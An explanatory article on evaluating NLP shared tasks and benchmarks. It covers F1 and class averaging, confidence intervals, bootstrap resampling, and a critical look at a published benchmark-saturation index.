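# Benchmark saturation: how to tell when a shared task has plateaued and whether small gains mean anything

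## What is a shared task and what does its score measure?

A shared task is a competition in which many teams run their systems on the same data and an organiser scores them all by the same rule. The format is common in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and it makes results comparable. If one group reports 85% on its own news articles and another reports 80% on its own medical abstracts, nobody can tell which method is better. Text mining for biology had this problem in the early 2000s. Hirschman, Yeh and colleagues (2005) recalled in *Overview of BioCreAtIvE* that each group had tackled a different problem and reported on a different data set, and that they set up the BioCreAtIvE competition in response.

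Researchers often keep running new systems on the test items for years after the competition ends. A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used this way to compare systems over time, is called a benchmark.

### An early example: finding gene names

In Task 1A of BioCreAtIvE, which ran in 2003, systems had to mark every mention of a gene or a related entity, such as a protein, in single sentences from the abstracts of biology papers. This is hard because some gene names are also ordinary English words, such as the fruit-fly genes "kayak", "midget" and "period".

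People with biological training had already marked the names by hand. Their marks are the gold labels, the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. These labels are human judgements, made with a page or two of description and no detailed guidelines. When the organisers rechecked part of the test set, they changed 25 of its roughly 6,000 answers.

In *BioCreAtIvE Task 1A*, Yeh, Morgan and colleagues (2005) report that the organisers gave teams 7,500 sentences with gold labels to train their systems, and another 2,500 as a development set for trying out variants and choosing settings. The test set held 5,000 sentences without labels, which the organisers renumbered so that teams couldn't tell from the numbers which abstract a sentence came from.

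The test set is kept apart from the training set because a system that had only memorised its training sentences would score perfectly on them. It is kept apart from the development set because teams use development scores to choose between versions of a system. A team that tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best development score has picked partly for quality and partly for luck, so that score overstates how good the system is. Only sentences that played no part in the choice give an unbiased score. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a competition on finding names of people, places and organisations in news stories, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003) gave this reason for separating the development and test sets.

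Fifteen teams entered the gene task, with up to four submissions each. The organisers compared every submission with the answer key and ranked the results. The best three teams scored 0.832, 0.826 and 0.824 on a measure called F1. A significance test found no reliable difference between first and second place, or between second and third.

### How a competition runs today

Most of this has moved to online platforms, which score submissions automatically and post them on a leaderboard, a public table of systems ranked by score. A competition on reading chest X-rays, described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), followed a typical schedule. The organisers released the training images on 24 November 2025. From 1 December to 19 January, teams could submit predictions on the development set and see their scores immediately. The organisers released the final test set on 20 January, and each team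 had until 4 February to submit up to five sets of predictions, without feedback.

Submission limits exist because every score a team sees reveals a little about the hidden labels. In *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), a competition on detecting food hazards, teams could submit up to 100 times while building their systems, but those rankings did not count. In the final phase, each team had one valid submission.

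A leaderboard score can also drop sharply between phases. In a 2026 competition, systems had to find descriptions of symptoms and other traits in full medical articles and assign them to the right patient. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.807 on the 20 development articles and 0.739 on the 100 test articles. The organisers' baseline, a simple reference system that they had not trained or tuned on the competition's training data, fell by almost the same amount, from 0.725 to 0.655. The drop therefore probably happened because the test articles were harder, not because teams had tuned too closely to the development set.

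Organisers differ in what they do with the gold labels afterwards. The organisers of a 2025 competition on texts that people label differently, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), published theirs to support later research, so nobody can run a blind test on those items again. By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 in which model developers never get access to the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

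### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, which suits multiple-choice tests. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (2026), on a competition in financial question answering, uses accuracy for test sets of 200 questions per language. A system that answers 160 of the 200 correctly has an accuracy of 0.80.

Accuracy works badly for finding names, because most words in a text belong to no name. The English test set of CoNLL-2003 has 46,435 words and punctuation marks and 5,648 names. Even if every name were two words long, a system that marked nothing at all would label about three quarters of the words correctly. So scorers leave the unmarked words out and count three things:

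- true positives (TP), the names that the system marked correctly
- false positives (FP), its false alarms
- false negatives (FN), the names it missed

Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the gold names that it found, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

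Suppose a test set has 500 gold names, and a system finds 450 of them, misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms. Precision and recall are both 450/500 = 0.90, and F1 is 900 / (900 + 50 + 50) = 0.90.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A system that marked only one name, and marked it correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.002. The ordinary average is about 0.50, but F1 is 0.004. One BioCreAtIvE team had a precision of 0.784 and a recall of 0.418, which gave it an F1 of 0.545.

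The score depends on what counts as finding a name. Under strict entity-level matching, the rule in CoNLL-2003, the system must get the first word, the last word and the type of the name exactly right. A near miss therefore counts as both a miss and a false alarm. In one BioCreAtIvE sentence, the gold answer was "LMW FGF-2", and a system that returned "The LMW FGF-2" would have made both errors. If all 50 misses and all 50 false alarms in the example above came about this way, the system would have located all 500 names and still had an F1 of 0.90.

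Several BioCreAtIvE teams named these boundaries as one of the hardest parts of the task. The organisers had softened the rule by listing acceptable alternatives for some answers (for example, "FGF-2" alone was accepted), and there was also interest in giving credit for inexact matches. Yeh and colleagues warned that a loose rule produces absurd results, because if a system may drop the first or last word of a name, "epsilon" counts as finding "PKC epsilon".

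### Averages over classes

Most tasks have several classes, and there is more than one way to boil them down to a single number. The micro average pools the counts of all classes and computes one F1 from the totals. The macro average computes F1 for each class separately and then takes the plain mean, so that a rare class weighs as much as a common one. Here are the same 500 names again, split into people and places:

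| | Gold names | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 450 | 430 | 20 | 20 | 0.956 |
| Places | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0.400 |
| Micro average | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.900 |
| Macro average | | | | | 0.678 |

Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "F1 = 0.90" can't tell that the system does poorly on places. Organisers who care about rare classes therefore tend to rank by macro F1. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) gives this reasoning for data dominated by one kind of psychological defence. When every item gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, because each wrong answer counts as one false alarm for the class the system chose and one miss for the class it should have chosen.

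Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table. Others average precision and recall over the classes and compute one F1 from those averages. The two formulas agree in the table because precision equals recall within each class. But Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that they can differ by as much as 0.5 and rank systems differently.

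The choice of average can change a ranking. In the first track of a 2026 competition on detecting the stance a text takes, the winner beat the runner-up by 0.8994 to 0.8960 on the official average of F1. On a second average that *StanceEval 2026* (2026) also reports, the runner-up leads by 0.6862 to 0.6646. The medical competition of Zhu and colleagues ranked teams by the mean of four F1 scores, and its ninth-placed team had the third-best micro F1 among the top ten for matching traits to patients. Opitz surveyed recent shared tasks and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for their choice of average.

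### The score on this test set and the score on all such items

The BioCreAtIvE organisers had a second blind test set in reserve. The winning system, which scored 0.832 on the first set, would probably score slightly higher or lower on the second, even with no change to the system, because some sentences would be easier and others harder.

A published score gives information about two quantities, which NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the system does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do, on average, on all items of the same kind. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, the test measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. People usually want to know the generalized accuracy, which a test set can only estimate. That estimate is more uncertain because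 it also depends on which items happened to be in the test. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

The standard error measures that luck. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains it with an imaginary experiment in which researchers measure the blood sugar of 36 people, take the mean, and repeat this thousands of times with a different 36 people from the same city. The standard error is the size of the scatter in those means. For a benchmark, test items take the place of people, and the standard error is roughly how far a system's score would typically stray from its long-run average if the organisers kept drawing new test sets of the same size. One test set is enough to estimate the standard error, but halving it takes four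 times as many items.

A 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the score to about two above it. With the method that Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, a system that gets 160 of 200 questions right has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Its interval goes from about 74.5% to 85.5%, which is wide enough to hold most of the top of many leaderboards. (F1 is a ratio of counts and not an average over items, so it needs a different formula.)

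The "95%" describes the method rather than any one interval. If researchers calculated many such intervals, on average 95% of them would contain the true value. Greenland and colleagues (2016) stress this in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and also stress that the 95% is guaranteed only if the assumptions behind the calculation are true. For benchmarks, the doubtful assumption is usually "items of the same kind". For example, the English test stories in CoNLL-2003 are Reuters news from December 1996. An interval around a score on them accounts for the chance that other, similar stories could have been drawn, but it doesn't show how well the system would do on this year's news or on medical records.

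### Why scores might stop rising

A plateau is a period in which the best score on a benchmark hardly rises. It can have any cause, whereas saturation also requires that the top systems be close to the highest score the benchmark allows. A plateau has five main possible causes, and more than one can apply at once. The test set may have so few items that real improvements can't be distinguished from chance variation. Some gold labels may be wrong, so that the scorer counts right answers as errors. Some items may be so ambiguous that competent people disagree about them, which limits the scores systems can reach. The scoring rule may give no credit for what systems are getting better at. Teams may also have fitted their systems so closely to one fixed test set that the latest gains do not carry over to new items.

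## When does a benchmark count as saturated?

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when systems match human performance, when they score close to 100%, when the top score has stopped rising, or when scores no longer separate the best systems. A benchmark often meets one of these conditions but not another. In BioCreAtIvE's gene-name task, a significance test found no reliable difference between the top two systems in 2003, but both still made many errors, with an F1 of about 0.83. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found no agreed working definition of saturation and proposed one, along with a formula that computes a number between 0 and 1 from a public leaderboard.

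### Human level, near-perfect scores and flat records

A model outscoring people is the easiest of these conditions to explain. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about an annual survey of the field, gives the example of a challenge in answering questions about images, on which the best model had reached 84.3% and people scored about 80%. But a test can still separate two systems that both outscore people, such as one at 84% and another at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues reject human performance as the threshold for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no human score or have one that researchers measured inconsistently.

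A fixed threshold avoids the need for a human score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracked 39 models on 14 benchmarks, uses a threshold of 90%. But 90% means different things on different tests. On 5,000 items with clean labels, a system at 90% still gets 500 wrong, so a better system can still score clearly higher. If a tenth of the gold labels are wrong, though, 90% may be about the highest score any system can get.

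Developers also tend to drop tests that have become too easy, so a test's disappearance from their reports may be weak evidence of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come with no MMLU score. It warns against reading too much into the missing scores, since a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

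A record score that has stopped rising is the best-documented possible sign of saturation. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public database of published results. It gives three reasons why a record might stop rising: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the benchmark's inherent ceiling. It uses "saturation" only for the last.

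One study took the 1,079 record curves that had at least five entries over at least a year and used an algorithm to sort them by shape. Of these, 460 looked most like steady growth, and 378 came close to their final level early and gained little afterwards. The other 241, more than a fifth, stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Calling one of those benchmarks saturated during the flat stretch would have been premature.

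A benchmark's scores can also look flat because nobody entered the results in the database. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues searched a sample of 365 papers for record scores missing from the database and estimated that it held about a third of all record scores, though this estimate rests on just 14 record-setting papers.

Researchers have not agreed on how long a record must stay flat before a benchmark counts as saturated. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that the best accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, had risen by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from 91%, and concluded that there was hardly any improvement left to make. A few months earlier, Ott and colleagues had used ImageNet as their example of continuous growth.

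### Saturation and stagnation

The remaining definition is based directly on whether the benchmark still separates systems. Researchers disagree about which systems it should separate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the best model with the median one and excludes four benchmarks where the normalised gap between them is below 0.05. Besides its 90% threshold, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* has a second criterion, that the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period shrinks towards zero. Akhtar and colleagues compare the top-ranked model with the fifth.

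These criteria can lead to different conclusions, because a leaderboard may have five tied systems at the top and many weak ones below. Such a benchmark is useless for choosing among the leaders but fine for checking whether a new small model is any good. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, similarly describes a benchmark with compressed top scores as still usable for coarse filtering but less reliable for fine ordering.

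Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the top systems are tied but their scores are still far below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

The difference matters when deciding whether to retire a benchmark. A saturated benchmark can't measure further progress, but a stagnated one may start separating systems again. In their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a case where models clustered below the ceiling until a breakthrough separated them. Stagnation can also occur because the scores are too noisy or the test is too coarse to show real differences.

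Calling two systems "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than calling them "equal". If one system scores 80% on a 20-question quiz and another scores 90%, the difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show they are equally good. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) groups together all models that a significance test can't separate from the best one, and acknowledges that the test may fail to find a difference only because of low statistical power, meaning too little data to detect it.

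### How the saturation index works

The index of Akhtar and colleagues needs only the number of test items, n, and the scores of the best and the fifth-best system, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the standard error of each score: SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of the number of items.
2. Combine the two into a standard error for the gap: SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² ).
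3. Divide the gap by that error to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap.
4. Convert R into the saturation index: S = exp(−R²).

R is the number of standard errors between first and fifth place. When the two scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap widens, S drops towards 0. The paper sorts S into five bins, and solving the formula backwards gives the value of R at each border:

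| Saturation level | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

The formula is unusual because it divides by an "effective" test size, n_eff, which is the square root of the number of questions, n. The ordinary formula divides by n. For a system that gets 160 of 200 questions right, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. With the square root, the 200 questions count as about 14, and the standard error grows to 10.6 points.

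On a large test the effect is much bigger. Suppose the best system scores 95.6% and the fifth 94.0% on 4,861 items, a difference of about 78 items. If the effective number of items is the square root of 4,861, or about 70, the standard errors are 2.5 points for the best system and 2.8 for the fifth, which combine to 3.8. The gap of 1.6 points is then 0.43 standard errors, and S = exp(−0.43²) ≈ 0.83, or "high" saturation. If we use all 4,861 items instead of the square root, the combined standard error is 0.45 points, the gap is 3.6 standard errors, and S is about 0.000003, which means the two systems are clearly separated.

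Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that the index would not depend too strongly on test size. Some discount to the test size is defensible, because questions that share a passage aren't independent and leaderboards mix results from different prompts and set-ups, so the ordinary standard error is often too small. But dependence between questions doesn't usually reduce the effective size to the square root of the number of questions. If questions came in groups of five that every system got entirely right or entirely wrong, the effective size would be a fifth of the number of questions, however long the test was. The square root instead divides a test of 100 questions by 10 and a test of 10,000 questions by 100.

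The choice of exponent affects the labels more than the order. The paper gives the figures behind S for five benchmarks. Replacing n^0.5 with n moves all five to a less saturated bin but leaves their order unchanged. Five cases are too few to show that the order always holds, but they show that a label such as "high saturation" depends heavily on the exponent.

### What "low" saturation can hide

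Another problem with the bins is that nearly all of the "low" bin, and all of the bins above it, consist of ties. By the usual convention and the paper's own criterion, two systems are tied at the 95% level when the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. S is about 0.02 when the gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, and higher for smaller gaps.

Even 1.96 is arguably too lenient, because it applies to two systems picked in advance, while the index compares the highest and lowest of five. If five systems were equally good and each took its own random sample of items, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors. That gap corresponds to an S of 0.07, so five equally good systems would typically be labelled "low saturation" if the standard errors were right.

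The five benchmarks with published figures show how the two problems interact. The last two columns below give the results of the same calculation using the true number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | S | R with true n | S with true n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
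| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | near 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | near 0 |

MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. Its top five models, all from 2025 or shortly before, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. That is saturation by any sensible definition, and the published S of 0.92 is consistent with it. With the true test size, the gap is 1.40 standard errors, which is still a tie, but S falls to 0.14 and the label changes to "low". Correcting the test size therefore doesn't fix the measure unless the bin boundaries also change.

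Akhtar and colleagues write that Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, still separates models well. Yet their own criterion classes the top five as tied, because R is 1.23, below the threshold of 1.96. The gap of 11.4 points looks decisive, and it amounts to almost nine standard errors when calculated with the true number of questions. The paper also describes the spread on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as larger than the measurement uncertainty, but it reports a spread of 6.7 points and a standard error of 8.6.

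The formula also doesn't account for the fact that both systems answer the same items and tend to get the same hard ones wrong, so it usually understates how reliable the gap between their scores is. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the two systems item by item, but it requires each system's individual answers, and public leaderboards often show only the totals.

### The missing ceiling

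The definition of saturation has two conditions, but the index measures only the tie. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the highest score observed so far for the ceiling, so the best system is always at the ceiling and the second condition is always met.

LiveBench, a general test with regularly refreshed questions, has the highest S in the table, 0.99, although its top scores are only about 79%. MATH-500 has a lower S, with top scores around 99%. The score level enters the formula through the term s(1 − s), but for a given gap it lowers S as scores approach 100%, when a measure of closeness to the ceiling should rise. On 1,000 items, a one-point gap gives an S of 0.99 when the scores are 50% and 49%, and 0.90 when they are 99% and 98%. This is statistically correct, since scores near 100% vary less by chance, but it means that S measures only how crowded the top scores are.

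The authors acknowledge that tight clustering at a low level doesn't mean systems have solved the task, and that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are rarely available. They wanted an index that anyone could compute from a leaderboard, without asking experts to estimate a ceiling for each benchmark. Leaving out the ceiling is reasonable for a survey of 60 benchmarks, but it matters a great deal for a decision about one benchmark.

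The simplest remedy is to report S alongside the best score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) does this for benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also showed high saturation, but most had top scores well below the maximum. On two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, scores were also clustered far below 100%. Majumdar suggests that these low plateaus come from ambiguity in the tasks, which no model could overcome. That may be right, but a temporary limit shared by all current models would produce the same pattern.

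### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from 61 technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark generally had to appear in at least five reports to be included. A team of 23 researchers then recorded properties such as age, number of items and answer format.

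They found that 29 of the 60 had an S of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. Other papers tend to repeat the result as "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated", which is probably too high. Under the square-root rule, a benchmark with more than about 116 items can have an S of 0.7 even when its first and fifth systems differ significantly by the ordinary formula. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is one of the 29, although its first and fifth models are 39 items and nearly three ordinary standard errors apart. Some of the 29 have stagnated rather than saturated, as LiveBench seems to have.

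Age and test size were most consistently linked with S when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend on its own was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that years of optimisation against the same fixed target push scores closer together, but they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from their data. Older tests are also easier for today's models because they were designed for weaker ones.

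Larger tests had lower S, which the paper attributes to better measurement resolution. But at least part of this link is arithmetic, because the formula for S includes n, the number of test items. If two systems score 85% and 80%, S is 0.92 on 100 items and 0.42 on 10,000, with no change in either system. Finding out whether larger tests stay useful for longer would require a measure that doesn't contain n, such as the raw gap between first and fifth place. Building larger tests is still good advice, because more items make it possible to detect smaller differences.

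Several popular safeguards showed no clear benefit:

- Private test sets, which developers keep hidden to prevent contamination (test items ending up in a model's training data), had S values similar to those of public ones.
- Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than those with closed formats such as multiple choice. This was a fairly even comparison, with 31 open and 28 closed benchmarks of similar age.
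- The 14 benchmarks that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10).
- The 16 multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than the 44 English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average compared with 49.

Akhtar and Reuel present most of these results in their slides as "myth busting". That is far too strong for private test sets, because the study had only four of them. (A version from February 2026 had counted eight.) Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study therefore had almost no chance of detecting a benefit from keeping test sets private on this yes-or-no measure, and its null result leaves the question open.

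The 60 benchmarks aren't fully independent. Six of them are MMLU or variants of it, including translations and a corrected edition, so the set provides less evidence than 60 independent benchmarks would.

Expert-written tests did look more durable than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated in the study despite long exposure. The authors are cautious here too, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the groups are hard to compare.

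### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. When many systems score near the maximum on a well-made benchmark that measures a clearly defined skill, they may simply have mastered the skill. A team that needs software to do arithmetic should be pleased when every candidate gets it right, since the team can then choose on price or speed.

Saturation becomes a problem when the scores bunch together for some other reason. The benchmark may be too small to detect real differences, or its tests may reject correct programs, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about the systems' abilities has been settled. They worry especially about regulators who rely on fixed lists of benchmarks and can't update them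 as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

Test items can still be useful after scores on a benchmark have saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a single item as saturated when the three strongest models from the previous half-year all get it right. The researchers then tested whether full transcripts from such items, including the models' reasoning and tool use, could predict how well the models would do on harder items. They used only transcripts with correct answers, so that accuracy could not inform the prediction.

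The best method was to have an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs. Across 16 models, its squared prediction error was about 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the scores. The baseline was weak because every model had a perfect score on these items, so it could only predict the average for each one. Even so, three other ways of reading the transcripts did not reliably beat it. The pairwise judge also failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten periods in mathematics and science. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a way that earlier models had not.

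## How far can an F1 score move by chance?

The system in the earlier example, which found 450 of 500 names and raised 50 false alarms, could easily score 0.88 or 0.92 instead of 0.90 on another test set of the same size and kind. On a test set ten times as large, the range would be about a third as wide. These figures come from a short calculation using only TP, FP and FN. The real range is often wider, because errors tend to cluster.

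### From accuracy to F1

The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy a on n questions is √( a(1 − a) / n ). For 450 right answers out of 500, the standard error is 0.0134, or 1.3 points, where a point is 0.01, and the 95% interval is about ±2.6 points. The formula works because accuracy is an average over a fixed number of items, each scored 0 or 1.

F1 is a ratio of counts. Its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, depends on how many false alarms the system raises, so it changes from one test set to the next along with the numerator. (Some question-answering benchmarks do give every answer its own F1, based on the words it shares with the gold answer, and average those. That average has an ordinary standard error, which comes from the spread of the individual scores. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the 0-or-1 formula for such scores, which tends to make the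 intervals too wide.)

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, set out a way around the problem. Let N = TP + FP + FN, the number of cases in which the gold labels, the system or both marked a name. Let p = TP / N, the share of those cases in which they agree. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by N gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2p / (1 + p)

Since p is an ordinary proportion, its standard error is √( p(1 − p) / N ). A small change in p changes F1 by that amount times the slope of the curve, which is 2 / (1 + p)². Statisticians call this step the delta method. The result is

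SE(F1) = 2 / (1 + p)² × √( p(1 − p) / N )

In the example, N is 550 and p is 450/550 = 0.818. The slope is 0.605 and the standard error of p is 0.0164, so the standard error of F1 is 0.00995. The 95% interval is 0.90 ± 0.02.

The English CoNLL-2003 test set has roughly 5,600 names. If precision equals recall, an F1 of 0.94 on this set means about 5,300 true positives, 340 misses and 340 false alarms. The same steps give a standard error of 0.23 points and an interval of about ±0.45 points.

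This interval is narrower than the one for an accuracy of 90% on 500 questions because the formula treats misses and false alarms as separate events, so good luck with one often offsets bad luck with the other. But under strict matching, a wrong boundary counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so the two can't offset each other. If every error were of that kind, F1 would equal the share of gold names that the system got exactly right, and its interval would be that of an accuracy, ±2.6 points for the 500 names and ±0.6 for CoNLL-2003. Most name-finding systems make both boundary errors and separate misses or false alarms, so their intervals should lie between the formula's and those for an accuracy.

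### How many names a test set needs

The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval in points, assuming precision equals recall. The last column shows the case where every miss is paired with a false alarm.

| Gold names | F1 = 0.80 | F1 = 0.90 | F1 = 0.94 | F1 = 0.90, errors paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.1 | ±4.4 | ±3.4 | ±5.9 |
| 250 | ±3.8 | ±2.8 | ±2.1 | ±3.7 |
| 500 | ±2.7 | ±2.0 | ±1.5 | ±2.6 |
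| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.1 | ±1.9 |
| 2,500 | ±1.2 | ±0.9 | ±0.7 | ±1.2 |
| 5,000 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 | ±0.5 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±0.4 | ±0.3 | ±0.6 |

Measuring an F1 of 0.94 to within 0.1 points would take about 115,000 names, roughly twenty times as many as CoNLL-2003 has. When papers report F1 to a tenth or a hundredth of a point, those last digits are therefore of little use in predicting how the system would do on new text.

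For accuracy, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) derived in *Classifier uncertainty* that the full width of the 95% interval for n items is at most about 2/√n. The interval can therefore be up to 20 points wide with 100 items and up to 2 points wide with 10,000. Achieving a width of w takes at most about 4/w² items. These limits assume the worst case, an accuracy of 50%. At 90%, the width is closer to 1.2/√n.

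Tötsch and Hoffmann also collected 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 samples. The uncertainty intervals for the rates of correctly recognised positives and negatives were often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. Only one of the 24 was published with confidence intervals. One classifier judged whether cocaine samples were of high purity, which some courts may take as a sign of intent to deal. It correctly recognised six of eight low-purity samples, or 75%, but the uncertainty interval runs from 43% to 95%. Tötsch and Hoffmann found their examples through an image search for small confusion matrices (tables of right and wrong predictions), so the collection shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

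### The bootstrap, and errors that come in clumps

The formula for F1 treats the N cases as independent, but names in the same document usually aren't. A system that takes "Leeds" for a place in a news story about Leeds United may make the same mistake ten times in that story and nowhere else in the test set, so those ten errors provide about as much information as one.

The bootstrap can allow for this. It imitates the drawing of new test sets by drawing from the one that exists. *RDMA* (2025), on finding rare diseases in health records, uses a version for micro F1 that resamples whole documents:

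1. Count TP, FP and FN separately for each document.
2. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the original test set, putting each one back after it is drawn. Some documents will appear two or three times and others not at all.
3. Add up the counts of the drawn documents and compute one F1 from the totals.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

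Resampling whole documents keeps the ten Leeds errors together, so the scores vary as much as they should. It also keeps near misses paired with their false alarms. Resampling single names would spread the errors more evenly across the resamples and make the interval too narrow.

A thousand resamples are often enough, but more take little extra time. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) used 9,999 in most experiments and found that one bootstrap took seconds. They compared several ways of turning resamples into an interval, and the simple percentile method in step 4 was the most robust.

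The effect of clumping depends on how many names share a document and how alike their results are. Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results for two names from the same document are no more alike than results for two from different documents, and 1 if each document is entirely right or entirely wrong. With m names per document, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. If the 500 names came from 25 documents of 20 names each, even a modest ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 2.9. The interval would widen from ±2.0 to ±3.3 points, as if the test set had only about 170 independent names.

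Miller computed standard errors for results from Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for related questions, and the effect of the adjustment varied a great deal. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error barely changed.

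*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the effect with the number of problems held constant. Qiu scored a small mathematics model on repeated draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was almost the same width in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

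Resampling whole templates helped, but with ten templates the interval still contained the true score only 85% of the time. The bootstrap can only reuse the groups in the sample, and ten groups are too few to show how much groups differ. With a single group, every resample is the same and the interval has no width. Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data, such as the published results of earlier systems on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

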